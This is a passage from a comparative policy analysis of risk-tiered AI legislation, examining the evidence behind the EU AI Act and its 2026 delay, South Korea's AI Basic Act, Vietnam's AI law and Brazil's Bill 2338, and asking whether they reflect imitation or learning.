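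Public concern was easier to document. In the European Commission's consultation, 83% of respondents rated the possibility of AI endangering safety as an important or very important concern. This measures worry among people who chose to respond, not how often AI causes accidents. The Commission conceded that "robust and representative evidence" of harm was scarce, because nobody was monitoring AI systematically.

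For the claim that tiers would reduce these harms, the Commission had no results at all. It compared five options:

| Option | What it would require | Expected protection, compared with no new law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A voluntary label for trustworthy AI | No more effective |
| 2 | Separate rules for particular problems and sectors | Partially more effective |
| 3 | Binding duties for high-risk AI | More effective |
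| 3+ | Option 3 plus voluntary codes for other AI | More effective |
| 4 | Binding duties for all AI | Much more effective |

These ratings rest on reasoning about each option's likely effects. Under option 3, for example, staff expected checks before sale to make violations much less likely, but they had no trial or comparable law to confirm this. The Commission expected option 4, which has no high-risk tier, to protect people best. It still preferred option 3+ because it judged that the extra protection did not justify imposing duties on all AI, which would burden many more companies and could prevent useful low-risk applications.

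The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) reproduces a draft estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 per application to meet the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance, which adds up to an initial cost of €9,000 to €14,500. It lists the main benefit, fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, as "Not quantifiable".

The board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, had rejected the first draft in December 2020. It wanted better grounds for the high-risk list and a clear account of what success would look like. It also asked for lessons from the United States, China and South Korea on matters such as legal certainty and the uptake of AI. The board approved the revised draft in March 2021 but still complained that it did not justify its cost figures or give their sources.

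Judged by timing and sources, the original tiers reflect learning about risk, because the court rulings and studies came before the tiers and the Commission cited them. That evidence supported a decision to regulate welfare systems or hiring software, but it could not show that self-assessment, documentation and logs would make either fairer.

### The objection to the product-safety template

Almada and Radu, whose argument Crum discusses, think the template itself is wrong for the purpose. They start from the powers that member states have given the EU, which let it harmonise rules for the single market but not legislate generally on fundamental rights. EU lawmakers therefore had to present a law that was partly about rights as a law about products.

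Product-safety law treats risk as the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity. If one heater in 10,000 catches fire and each fire causes €50,000 of damage, the expected damage is €5 per heater. This calculation is much harder for a hiring program that slightly lowers the score of every applicant over 50. No single applicant may be able to show that the program cost them a job, and there is no agreed way to put a monetary value on unfair treatment. But if hundreds of employers buy the program, the small disadvantages add up to exclusion from a line of work. Almada and Radu worry that a method designed for measurable accidents will miss cumulative harms like this one.

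Providers have to translate the Act's abstract requirements into software, with help from technical standards. Critics also object that private bodies write those standards and the public seldom has a say in them, so decisions about what counts as discrimination can end up looking like engineering decisions.

If other countries copy the Act, they will copy these weaknesses too. Almada and Radu call this a side effect of the Brussels effect. Most governments don't share the EU's constitutional limits and could protect rights directly. When the text test is applied to later cases, a national law that uses the EU's product-safety framework without the EU's reason for it is therefore more likely to be a copy than an adaptation.

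Almada and Radu's criticism of the product-safety template has limits. The template has been enforced for decades, and many manufacturers already know how to work with it. The Act also goes beyond product safety by banning some practices and requiring certain deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The high-risk duties have never applied, so neither Almada and Radu's claim that they will protect rights poorly nor the Commission's claim that they will protect them well has been tested.

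### The case that the Act is an experiment

Crum offers the strongest case that learning is central to the Act, relying on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance. In this theory, several governments face the same problem and none of them knows the best solution. Each tries its own rules, watches what happens elsewhere, copies selectively and adjusts. Their rules may eventually converge on whatever works, or stay different because their circumstances differ. No one is in charge of this process, whereas in the theory of the Brussels effect, the EU sets the world's rules.

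Crum finds several signs of this in the Act:

- Most of its duties are procedural. The hiring company has to manage risks and document its choices, but the law leaves open what a good result would be, so regulators can tighten or relax the standard as they gain experience.
- Lawmakers had already changed course once. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, they added the chapter on general-purpose models to a draft that classified AI by use.
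- The Act now contains two competing approaches. National authorities supervise most high-risk uses, while an office in Brussels supervises general-purpose models. Crum expects that one approach may come to dominate the other.
- The European bodies that write the technical standards work closely with counterparts abroad, so foreign experience can influence what the EU's general requirements mean in practice.

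There is also a formal route for revision, because the Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses without a new law.

This shows that the Act allows for learning, but not that anyone has learned. Crum describes the article as an assessment made in advance, since it was too early to observe the Act's effects. An open-ended law is also easy to revise for reasons other than evidence. Crum notes that by 2025 the Commission was considering a pause under pressure from the US government and from European companies and politicians. Testing the theory therefore requires a case in which the EU changed the law and gave its reasons.

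### What the 2026 delay responded to

That test came with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament gives 29 May 2026 as the adoption date, while Raposo says Parliament adopted it in June. The legal text is dated 8 July. The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun to apply.

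| Change | New date | Reason in the legal text |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring, postponed by 16 months | 2 December 2027 | Late standards, guidance and national authorities; rising costs |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products postponed by a year | 2 August 2028 | The same |
| Duty to ensure that staff understand AI reduced to a duty to support their learning | 27 July 2026 | Burden on companies, especially small ones |
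| More time to mark AI-generated content, for generators already on the market | 2 December 2026 | Time to adapt without disrupting the market |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Spread of "nudification" apps and the harm they cause |

The EU delayed the high-risk duties for reasons of readiness and cost. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards that companies would use to comply. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament reports that they published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Without standards, the provider of the hiring program would have had to work out for itself what "suitably accurate" meant and risk a fine if an authority disagreed.

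Officials did learn something from this about how easily the policy could be implemented, which is one of the three kinds of success that Maggetti and Gilardi distinguish. They could not learn whether the policy achieves its goals, because no hiring company had yet been subject to the duties. The change to the staff-training duty comes closer to learning from experience, because that duty had applied since February 2025. Even there, the European Union cites the burden on companies and questions whether strict duties suit all of them, but gives no measurement of whether staff understood AI better.

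The ban on sexual images, by contrast, is consistent with learning about risk, because lawmakers saw a harm spreading and wrote a rule aimed at it. The same regulation therefore tightened the law where there was new evidence of danger and postponed it where compliance was proving difficult.

The result is mixed for Crum's theory. The EU revised the Act quickly, as the theory would predict. But experimentalist governance also requires governments to compare results, and none of the regulation's 47 recitals (the numbered paragraphs that explain its purpose) refers to experience in another country. That omission is weak evidence, as is the absence of any mention of American pressure, but it means the official reasons don't support the idea of mutual learning.

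Raposo, who considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, is right that the Omnibus mostly bought time. It did make some substantive changes, such as narrowing the definition of a safety component and moving AI in machinery largely under the separate law on machines. But it left the hiring provider's main duties almost unchanged. If lawmakers had concluded that these duties did not work, they would probably have rewritten them rather than scheduled them for 2027.

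### What had taken effect, and when

The dates below, for use in the timing test in later cases, come from the European Union's amending regulation and the European Parliament's timeline.

| Date | Step in the EU | What other governments could study from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | A draft, its expected costs and the debate about it |
| 12 July 2024 | EU publishes the final text, in force from 1 August | The final duties, but no experience with them |
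| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans and the staff-training duty apply | Early experience with the bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models and most rules on penalties apply | How developers of these models respond |
| 27 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus enters into force | The EU's reasons for delay |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules apply, including transparency duties | Early experience with chatbot disclosure and labels |
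| 2 December 2026 | New ban on sexual images applies; marking duty extends to older generators | Early experience with both |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to Annex III uses | First experience with the hiring tool's duties |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products | First experience with AI in products such as medical devices |

When Peru passed its law in July 2023, the EU had only a draft. South Korea enacted its law in January 2025, shortly before the first European bans applied. When Vietnam passed its law in December 2025, those bans and the duties for general-purpose models were in effect, but the high-risk duties were still two years away. None of these legislatures could have known how the EU's high-risk tier worked in practice.

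Evidence will also build up slowly after 2027. If the hiring program is on the market before 2 December 2027, the provider can keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. Only programs intended for use by public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

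## South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took full effect on 22 January 2026. According to Park, it was the first economy-wide AI law to do so, almost two years before the EU's high-risk duties are due to apply.

### From 19 bills to one law

South Korea planned an AI law before the European Commission proposed its own. In December 2019 the government's National AI Strategy called for a basic legal framework for AI and a policy of allowing new uses first and regulating them later. The Ministry of Science and ICT assigned the drafting to one of its agencies, and between 2020 and 2023 it convened four task forces made up mainly of lawyers and academics.

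An early bill reached the National Assembly on 1 July 2021, ten weeks after the Commission published its proposal. Members of that Assembly introduced eleven bills in all, and in February 2023 a subcommittee approved a merged version that kept the principle of "allow first, regulate later". Civic groups objected, and the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the principle. The International Bar Association's *Technology* also reports that critics thought the early legislation put industry ahead of citizens. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024.

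The next Assembly started over with nineteen bills. Its science committee merged them on 26 November 2024, four and a half months after the EU published its final text. During the review, lawmakers dropped the contested principle and renamed "high-risk AI" as "high-impact AI", the term used in Canada's failed bill. On 17 December, the chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee argued for passing the bill first and fixing any gaps later by amendment. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December, a few weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. It received 260 of 264 votes, according to Andrews in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The act became law on 21 January 2025, and companies and the ministry had a year to prepare.

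### What counts as high-impact AI

Under the Act, an AI system is high-impact if it operates in one of ten listed areas and is likely to significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Some of these areas concern safety, such as nuclear facilities, drinking water, medical devices and transport. Others concern rights, such as hiring, lending, public services, school assessment and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations.

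A company that provides high-impact AI has these main duties:

1. It checks in advance whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the ministry to confirm the answer.
2. It tells users beforehand that the product runs on such AI.
3. It draws up a plan for managing risks.
4. It prepares to explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used in training, as far as this is technically feasible.
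5. It adopts a plan to protect users, assigns people to oversee the system and keeps records of all these measures.
6. It makes an effort to assess the effects on fundamental rights. There is no penalty for failing to do so, but public bodies must give priority to products that have gone through an assessment.

Most of this list resembles the EU's duties for high-risk AI, but the Korean law has a simpler structure. Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) compares the EU's four risk levels with a Korean scheme that applies most duties to high-impact AI and transparency duties to generative AI. The Korean statute also assigns every duty to a single category, the "AI business operator", while the EU divides them between providers and deployers.

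Lawmakers say that 80–90% of the act promotes the AI industry rather than regulating it, according to Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an analysis for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the technology think tank ITIF praises the act for combining strategy, promotion and regulation, but says its "blunt regulatory mandates" threaten the rest of it.

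### Why the ministry followed Brussels

Park's explanation focuses largely on the science ministry, whose AI division descends from the old communications ministry. That ministry began as a postal agency and extended its authority to telecoms, then internet providers, then digital platforms. AI was the next field, and several ministries were competing for authority over it. A law covering every industry would give the science ministry a role in all of them, whereas a sector-by-sector approach would leave banking AI to the financial regulators and medical AI to the health authorities.

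The ministry also wanted a law quickly. Park grants that this was partly due to public expectations, because Korean media and voters tend to blame the government when an accident happens and no law exists to punish it. To pass a law quickly, the ministry needed a coalition. Civic groups such as People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy wanted an EU-style law that banned some practices, progressive lawmakers wanted strong safeguards, and the ministry wanted a legal basis for promoting AI. Combining safeguards and promotion in one bill gave each side a reason to support it, and making the duties and fines lighter than the EU's kept industry's costs down. Lawmakers on the science committee also wanted to be early with an AI law.

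Park is an unusually close witness, which also creates a risk of bias. The study discloses that the science ministry funded it through grants, and presents the ministry's support for a critical paper as a sign of the country's commitment to free speech. The funding does not seem to have made the account flattering, since the study accuses the ministry of expanding its own power. Park's long campaign against the EU model is a likelier source of bias. Park advised the ministry not to follow that model in 2021, published an op-ed against it in 2023, and later chaired the subcommittee whose draft became the prototype for the government's reform plan. That record gives Park a reason to portray the law as a thoughtless copy. The dates and legal texts in the study are easy to check, but some of the claims about motive rest on what officials "informally implied".

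### The drafting errors

Park finds several mistakes in Article 31, which contains the transparency duties. Its second paragraph requires companies to indicate that generative AI produced an output. Its third requires them to disclose that realistic synthetic sound, images or video came from AI. An AI-generated video of a politician falls under both, so the paragraphs largely duplicate each other. Park attributes the mistakes to uneven expertise among members of the science committee, which also oversees broadcasting and spends much of its energy on partisan disputes about it. Eleven of its twenty members were former journalists, and three had a background in science or technology.

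The article also requires companies to notify "users", but the person who asked for a fake video already knows it is fake, and the people who need to know are the voters who later see it on social media. The act also does not apply to ordinary individuals who make and post deepfakes, although Park says they are responsible for most of them. It does not specify whether a mark must be visible or can be only machine-readable.

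The ministry tried to fix this gap through the enforcement decree, the detailed rules that accompany the act. If content stays inside an AI service, a logo or line of text in the interface is enough. Once someone downloads or shares the content, the file itself needs a mark. A machine-readable mark must come with at least one visible or audible notice, and for deepfakes the mark itself must be one that people can perceive. In practice, the decree extends the notice to third parties and gives them some of the protection that the statute left out.

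### How the ministry changed whom the law protects

For high-impact AI, rulemaking moved protection in the opposite direction. The act defines two kinds of AI business operator: those who develop and provide AI, and those who provide products or services by using it. Lawyers had generally taken the second kind to mean deployers, such as an employer that uses a hiring program. The ministry worried about burdening every industry at once, so in its guidelines it emphasized the word "provide" and interpreted the second kind as companies that supply AI products to others, including resellers. An employer that only uses the program therefore counts as a "user", whom the law protects.

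Suppose a developer sells its CV-ranking program through a reseller to a supermarket chain, which uses it on job applicants. The roles compare as follows under Park's reading of the two laws.

| Party | EU AI Act | Korean act, as the ministry interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider, with high-risk duties | Operator, with high-impact duties |
| Reseller | Distributor, with lighter duties | Operator, with high-impact duties |
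| Supermarket | Deployer, with duties towards applicants | User, entitled to protection |
| Job applicant | Affected person, entitled to protection | Affected person, with no protection beyond the impact assessment |

The law now protects the supermarket from the software company, even though the supermarket decides whom to hire. Park compares this to telecoms regulation, where customers, including businesses, need protection from a powerful network operator. AI developers rarely have such power over a hospital or a large employer, which can protect itself by contract.

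The change also gave developers and resellers duties they may be unable to carry out. Under the guidelines, a developer should monitor its system in use and collect feedback, even if it has no contact with the people concerned. It should also train the companies that offer its AI to others, which is hardly possible when anyone can download the model from a public website. Resellers, many of them startups, have to assess effects on fundamental rights by imagining how their customers might use the product.

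The ministry's position is less firm than it looks in the table. Its guidelines recommend that companies consider affected persons too, despite the wording of the statute. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and Park thinks judges could well treat the second kind of operator as a deployer after all.

The confusion had not cleared by late 2026. At a seminar covered by ZDNet Korea's reporter 김 (2026) in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Korean firm Bae, Kim & Lee, raised the case of a bank that screens loan applicants with AI it built itself. The bank provides its customers with loans, not AI, so it could argue that it is neither kind of operator and need not tell applicants about the AI. Kang said the law should rule out this interpretation, but did not claim that the bank is exempt.

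Even a company that is clearly an operator may have few duties. The guidelines treat hiring as high-impact only when it is fully automated, which would leave out many programs that rank applicants for a human manager. Kang pointed out that it is still unclear how much an AI score may influence a decision before the system counts as high-impact. According to the ministry, few uses other than highly automated self-driving cars currently qualify. Yet the decree exempts self-driving cars from some or all operator duties if they comply with the laws for their sector.

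The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it imposes no fines and investigates only serious matters such as deaths or human rights abuses. Companies had asked for more time. In a December 2025 survey that Lee cites, 98% of 101 Korean AI startups did not feel ready to comply.

### Timing, sources, text and exposure

None of the EU's duties applied when the National Assembly voted, so Korea could not have learned from their results. The 2019 strategy is evidence against the simplest version of the imitation explanation, because Korea had decided to have an AI law before there was a European text to copy. But it had not yet settled what form the law would take.

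Several scandals at home make learning about risk a serious alternative explanation. Lee describes the chatbot iLuda, which its operator suspended in 2021 for abusive language within two weeks of its launch. Lee also mentions the 2024 scandal over sexual deepfakes and the fake images of Lee Jae Myung, then a presidential candidate, that circulated before the 2025 election. The act had already passed when the election images appeared, so only the two earlier scandals could have helped cause it. They help explain why lawmakers wanted labels and acted in a hurry, but neither involved nuclear plants, lending or school assessment. Other Korean laws deal with deepfakes more directly, banning them before elections and making it a crime to view sexual ones, while the AI Basic Act only requires such images to carry a label.

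The sources that officials used suggest that Korea followed the EU, though not only the EU. The ministry asked experts about the EU's approach immediately after the Commission's 2021 proposal. Its guidelines for high-impact AI draw on the EU's act, a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST and a Korean industry guideline. In its guideline on impact assessments, the ministry goes further and commits to revising the Korean method once the EU publishes its own template. Park reasonably asks why Korea put the assessment duty into effect before that template was finished.

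Some experts reject the idea of EU influence. Seth Hays, who runs the consultancy APAC GATES, told Andrews that the bill showed no sign of a Brussels effect. He saw it as a practical response to Korean concerns, above all deepfakes, against which the authorities were then running a seven-month crackdown. He also expected, largely correctly, that the detailed rules would be friendly to industry. Hitachi Vantara's *Skepticism as South Korea tackles AI regulation* quotes a similar verdict from researchers at the European Centre for International Political Economy, who find the law closer to American executive orders that promote AI. But both arguments concern the law's strictness and purpose, and a government can borrow a structure and then loosen it. In Andrews's article, the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min saw similarities to the EU's act in the duties on high-impact AI, but expected the Korean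 law to be less stringent at first.

The text supports Min. The overlapping paragraphs in Article 31 resemble two separate duties in the EU's act, which requires providers to mark synthetic content in machine-readable form and deployers to disclose deepfakes. The Korean version gives both duties to the same category of company, which would explain why they now look redundant. Article 31 also allows artists to disclose a deepfake in a way that does not "hinder the exhibition or enjoyment" of the work, and the EU's Article 50 has an exception in almost the same words. These similarities are better evidence of borrowing than a shared list of risky sectors, which two governments could easily draw up separately. But Korea also changed a good deal. It left out the EU's bans, required companies only to make an effort to carry out impact assessments, and took a key term from Canada.

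Exposure to trade does little to explain the choice. Park observes that Korea had no single market to harmonise with, and nothing in Park's account suggests that the EU made market access conditional on an AI law. Foreign pressure came mostly from American companies, which favoured lighter rules. Park says the Korean government weighed their views with the US alliance and possible trade disputes in mind. Korea also had strong companies of its own to consider. Naver had about 63% of the domestic search market in 2025 and Google 30%, and Park thinks the survival of such firms helped Korea depart from the EU's approach.

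### Learning or industry pressure after 2024

The reversal test is the most informative because the model began to change almost as soon as Korea had copied it. Canada's bill expired in January 2025. In April, a Korean lawmaker with a scientific background proposed a three-year postponement, but the science committee did not support it. On 19 November, the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's duties for high-risk AI. Korea kept its starting date and suspended the fines instead.

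The ministry raised the idea of a grace period in its draft decree in September 2025 and set the minimum at a year on 12 November, one week before the Commission's proposal, so South Korea did not simply wait for the EU's decision. Lee nevertheless counts the EU's difficulties among the reasons for the grace period, along with domestic demand for delay. A change of party is unlikely to explain the softening, which continued after progressives, who had pushed for stricter safeguards, won the presidency in 2025.

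The industry-pressure reading is plausible. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* describes the Act as an "empty shell" built to spare companies any real burden. For example, foreign firms must appoint a Korean representative only if they exceed thresholds such as annual revenue of 1 trillion won or a million domestic users. The narrower definition of high-impact AI and the suspended fines also fit this reading.

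Industry lobbying explains the new division of duties less well. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and OpenAI among others, asked the government in October 2025 to define the responsibilities of developers and deployers clearly. The final guidelines made them less clear and moved duties onto developers. Startups had complained about the burden, and those that resell AI ended up with more of it. The employers, banks and hospitals that use AI clearly benefited. The change looks more like the work of a ministry that wanted to limit the law's reach without asking the Assembly to amend it.

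South Korean policymakers have learned some things, mostly about whether the law is workable. In February 2026, the presidential council on AI strategy adopted a plan that criticises the act's regulatory provisions as unclear and hard to enforce. The plan instructs the ministry to make "affected persons" the protected group and to separate the roles of developers, distributors and deployers. Both changes would bring the law closer to the EU's, as would one of the nine amendment bills that lawmakers introduced between late June and early August. That bill would have developers add machine-readable marks and service operators add visible ones, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Another would exempt simple edits such as colour correction, and a third would extend the high-impact category to AI that assigns work to employees.

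These proposals come mainly from reading the law closely and anticipating problems. None is based on measurements of whether applicants or patients are better off, and with so few qualifying systems and no fines, there is little to measure. The 2026 amendments dealt with other matters. One that took effect in July covered public purchasing of AI and support for vulnerable groups (이데일리, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026), and another in October covered sharing training data (이, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*, 2026). In November the presidential council decided that new rules for companies should clarify existing duties before adding any, except where misuse endangers life or basic rights and existing laws cannot handle it (김, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, 2026).

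The Korean case is best described as imitation followed by a retreat to limit the cost to business, with some learning about workability. Learning about results almost certainly played no part in the 2024 vote. Imitation was probably the main source of the high-impact rules, with a likelihood of perhaps 75%. The main doubt concerns motive, because on Park's account the ministry valued the EU's model less for its prestige than for the authority it would bring. In Braun and Gilardi's terms, copying raised the political payoff of a new law, while beliefs about the law's effectiveness mattered little. It is less certain, at around 60%, that the ministry narrowed the law mainly to limit business costs, since genuine doubts about the drafting would have led to the same change. The labelling duty is a partial exception, because scandals at home gave lawmakers a reason to act whatever the EU had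 done.

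## Risk-tier laws and bills in Vietnam, Brazil and Colombia

Vietnam, Brazil and Colombia all chose risk tiers for their AI rules. Vietnam wrote its law in a few months, while South Korea spent five years on its own and still left companies unsure who had to comply. Brazil has debated a bill since 2023, and Colombia's ministers and legislators have introduced several. In 2024 the EU bought very roughly 10–15% of the goods exports of each of the three countries, so dependence on the European market does little to explain why only Vietnam has a law.

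### Vietnam's three tiers

In mid-2025 Vietnam's National Assembly passed a law on the digital technology industry that included a chapter on AI. The chapter took effect on 1 January 2026, but a separate AI law replaced it on 1 March. Assembly chair Trần Thanh Mẫn argued that the country needed a comprehensive framework for developing and using AI, according to Việt Nam News' *NA Standing Committee debates draft Law on Artificial Intelligence*.

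Vietnam drafted and passed its AI law quickly. Drafts 2.0 and 5.0 are dated four days apart, 6 and 10 October 2025, and public consultation closed on 20 October. The government's submission (Chính phủ, *Tờ trình dự án, dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, 2025) is dated 7 November, and the Assembly passed the law 33 days later, on 10 December.

The law, Quốc hội's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), has three tiers:

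| Tier | AI systems in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High | Could do significant damage to life, health, rights, national or public interests, or national security | Assessment before use, risk management, data controls, records, human oversight |
| Medium | Could mislead or manipulate people who do not realise that they are dealing with AI or its output | Disclosure and labels |
| Low | Everything else | Explanations to the authorities if there are signs of a violation |

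In Vietnam, a company that sells a CV-ranking program to a supermarket chain decides which risk tier the program belongs to, and can ask the science ministry for guidance. If the tier is medium or high, the company must notify the ministry before anyone uses the program. Vietnam's notification rule is stricter than the EU's because it also covers ordinary chatbots.

If the program is high-risk, the company checks that it meets the law's requirements or hires a registered body to do so. Outside certification is compulsory only for systems on a list that the prime minister draws up. The supermarket must make sure people can intervene. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a deployer such as the supermarket also has to compensate anyone the program harms, and can then seek reimbursement from the supplier.

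In November, VJST's *The Law on Artificial Intelligence must ensure four key pillars* (2025) reported that the government's draft had a fourth tier for "unacceptable" risk. The final law instead has a separate article of prohibited acts. It still bans systems that exploit vulnerable people or use fake people and events for systematic, seriously harmful deception, so the change is largely in form.

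### Vietnam's text beside the EU's

The definition of an AI system is where the two laws come closest.

| Element | EU AI Act | Vietnam's law |
|---|---|---|
| Basic term | Machine-based system | Machine-based system |
| Autonomy | Designed to operate with varying levels of it | Designed to perform AI capabilities with varying levels of it |
| Adaptation | May adapt after deployment | Able to adapt by itself after deployment |
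| Objectives | Explicit or implicit | Explicitly set or implicitly formed |
| Process | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Infers from input data to generate outputs |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | The same four, in the same order |
| Effect | Can influence physical or virtual environments | Can influence physical or digital environments |

The EU took most of its definition from the OECD, so this match alone does not prove that Vietnam copied the EU. The order of the elements is stronger evidence. The OECD puts autonomy and adaptation in a separate sentence at the end. The EU moved them to the front and added the word "designed", and Vietnam's version has both changes.

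The EU's definition of an AI system makes adaptation after deployment optional, but Vietnam's wording can be read as requiring it. On that reading, a CV-ranking program whose model stays fixed after sale would not be an AI system. Officials are unlikely to apply the law that way, but the slip suggests that the drafters were reworking someone else's sentence.

The labelling article is further evidence of borrowing. It divides the marking and labelling duties between providers and deployers the same way the EU's Act does. Its exception for creative works is nearly the same as those in the EU's and South Korea's acts, and three legislatures are unlikely to have arrived at it separately.

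The resemblance ends at the list of high-risk uses, which Vietnam's statute leaves to the prime minister. The nearest equivalents in the statute are Article 6, which names fields that need stricter risk management, and Article 9, which sets out general criteria such as the number of users and the effect on human rights.

| High-risk area in the EU | Treatment in Articles 6 and 9 of Vietnam's law |
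|---|---|
| Biometrics | Not named |
| Critical infrastructure | Not named |
| Education | Named, including risks in assessing and classifying learners |
| Employment | Not named |
| Essential services, such as credit | Covered only by a general reference to "essential" fields |
| Law enforcement | Not named |
| Migration | Not named |
| Justice and democratic processes | Not named |
| Medical devices (through product-safety law) | Health care named, including patient safety and reliability in real conditions |

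Vietnam therefore borrowed the definition and much of the structure, but not the EU's decisions about which uses are dangerous. The drafts were closer to the European text. VIBonline's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), the draft of 6 October, defines general-purpose models and systemic risk. The VIBonline draft of 10 October defines "systemic risk" and "substantial change" much as the EU does. The final law's definitions include neither term, so Vietnam dropped systemic risk, the concept the EU uses to single out the most capable models.

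### Whether Vietnam is a case of the Brussels effect

Baker McKenzie calls the law "a clear manifestation of the Brussels effect" and points to its risk classification and other concepts similar to the EU's. *Setting the standards for AI* (Mulrenan, 2026) reports that Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington research group, also thinks Vietnam based its law on the EU's. If "Brussels effect" means only that European rules appear in another country's statute, the definition and the labelling article show that they are right.

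The claim is much weaker as an explanation of why Vietnam acted. The legal scholar Anu Bradford's theory, as Mulrenan summarises it, attributes the EU's influence to its market size, its strict standards and the preference of multinational companies for one set of rules everywhere. Baker McKenzie's evidence is about wording and includes no trade data or evidence of EU requests or lobbying by exporters. A Vietnamese company that sells AI in the EU has to obey the AI Act whether or not Vietnam has a similar law.

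Some evidence suggests a softer economic motive. The Assembly's science committee hoped the law would encourage "mutual recognition of technologies" and improve Vietnam's position in global value chains, according to VJST's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Việt Nam News' *National Assembly sets legal framework to guide responsible AI growth* reported that one deputy argued the law had to align with international and regional norms, and mentioned the Communist Party's target of making Vietnam a regional leader in AI. These are reasons to resemble other countries, but the EU did not impose any of them as a condition.

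The official reasons for the law show little learning about risk. Science minister Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng told the Assembly that the draft drew selectively on foreign laws and practical experience, but the published summaries name no country and describe no results. Trần Thanh Mẫn called the risk tiers "a creative highlight", although they are the least original part of the law. *Xây dựng khung pháp lý về trí tuệ nhân tạo*, by the Vietnamese scholars Thái, Nguyễn and Nguyễn, does compare the EU's detailed rules with Japan's policy-oriented law and Britain's principles. Comparing designs is useful to a drafter but cannot show which design works.

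Learning about risk has slightly better support. In its submission, the government warned of deepfakes used for fraud and defamation, and the law's labelling duties address that danger. The government also mentioned autonomous weapons, but that warning cannot explain the law's contents because the law exempts AI used solely for defence.

Vietnam adapted the law to its own worries about red tape. Ninh (2025) reported in *Developing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* that the science committee thought the draft's requirements for technical documents and logs were too detailed, and wanted to "shift strongly to ex-post supervision", meaning checks after a system is in use. The final law requires only the records needed for assessments and later inspections. It also protects source code and trade secrets from disclosure.

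### Brazil's Bill 2338

Brazil, like South Korea, was working on AI legislation before it had a European text to follow. Bill 21 of 2020, from the Chamber of Deputies, proposed foundations, principles and guidelines for AI. Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco introduced Bill 2338 in 2023, two years after the European Commission's proposal. A Senate committee considered the two bills together with several others, as the agenda in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) shows. Bill 2338, which has risk tiers, was the one that advanced.

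The case for Pacheco's bill rested partly on conditions in Brazil. The digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede argued in its *Nota Técnica Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) that unregulated AI would reproduce the structural discrimination already present in Brazilian society, including racism. According to Mulrenan, Sönke Lund of the International Bar Association sees the bill as an attempt to combine European risk classification with this local priority.

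The committee was due to vote in July 2024, but its chair postponed the vote. In late November the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, presented a new version, which he said balanced fundamental rights against the conditions for technological development, Brasil de Fato reported. Senators proposed almost 200 amendments before the parties reached a deal, and the full Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024).

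The Senate's version kept several EU-style elements. It grades AI systems by risk, based on an assessment of their impact on human life and fundamental rights, and applies different rules to each grade. Lund also lists human oversight and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

The clearest Brazilian addition concerns copyright. According to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026), the bill would make AI developers pay rights holders. The EU's AI Act requires no such payment, so the provision is hard to explain as imitation. It also gives publishers and artists a reason to support a bill that many companies dislike.

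Companies have continued to object to the bill in the Chamber, which received it in March 2025. The Chamber's special committee held twelve public hearings between May and September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). A May 2026 commentary in the business newspaper Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) argued that the bill, if left unchanged, could undermine the predictability it is meant to provide.

*Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote in June. Motta said the rapporteur had not finished the report, other business was blocking the agenda, and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate. Congress then postponed the vote until after the October elections. The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, so the duties the Senate kept may still change.

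Meanwhile, other Brazilian institutions have moved ahead with narrower rules. The Superior Electoral Court set companies strict requirements for the 2026 elections, according to Startupi. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that in June the Chamber's science committee approved the separate consumer bill on AI, which also includes a right to have data deleted and audits for algorithmic discrimination.

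### Colombia's Bill 025

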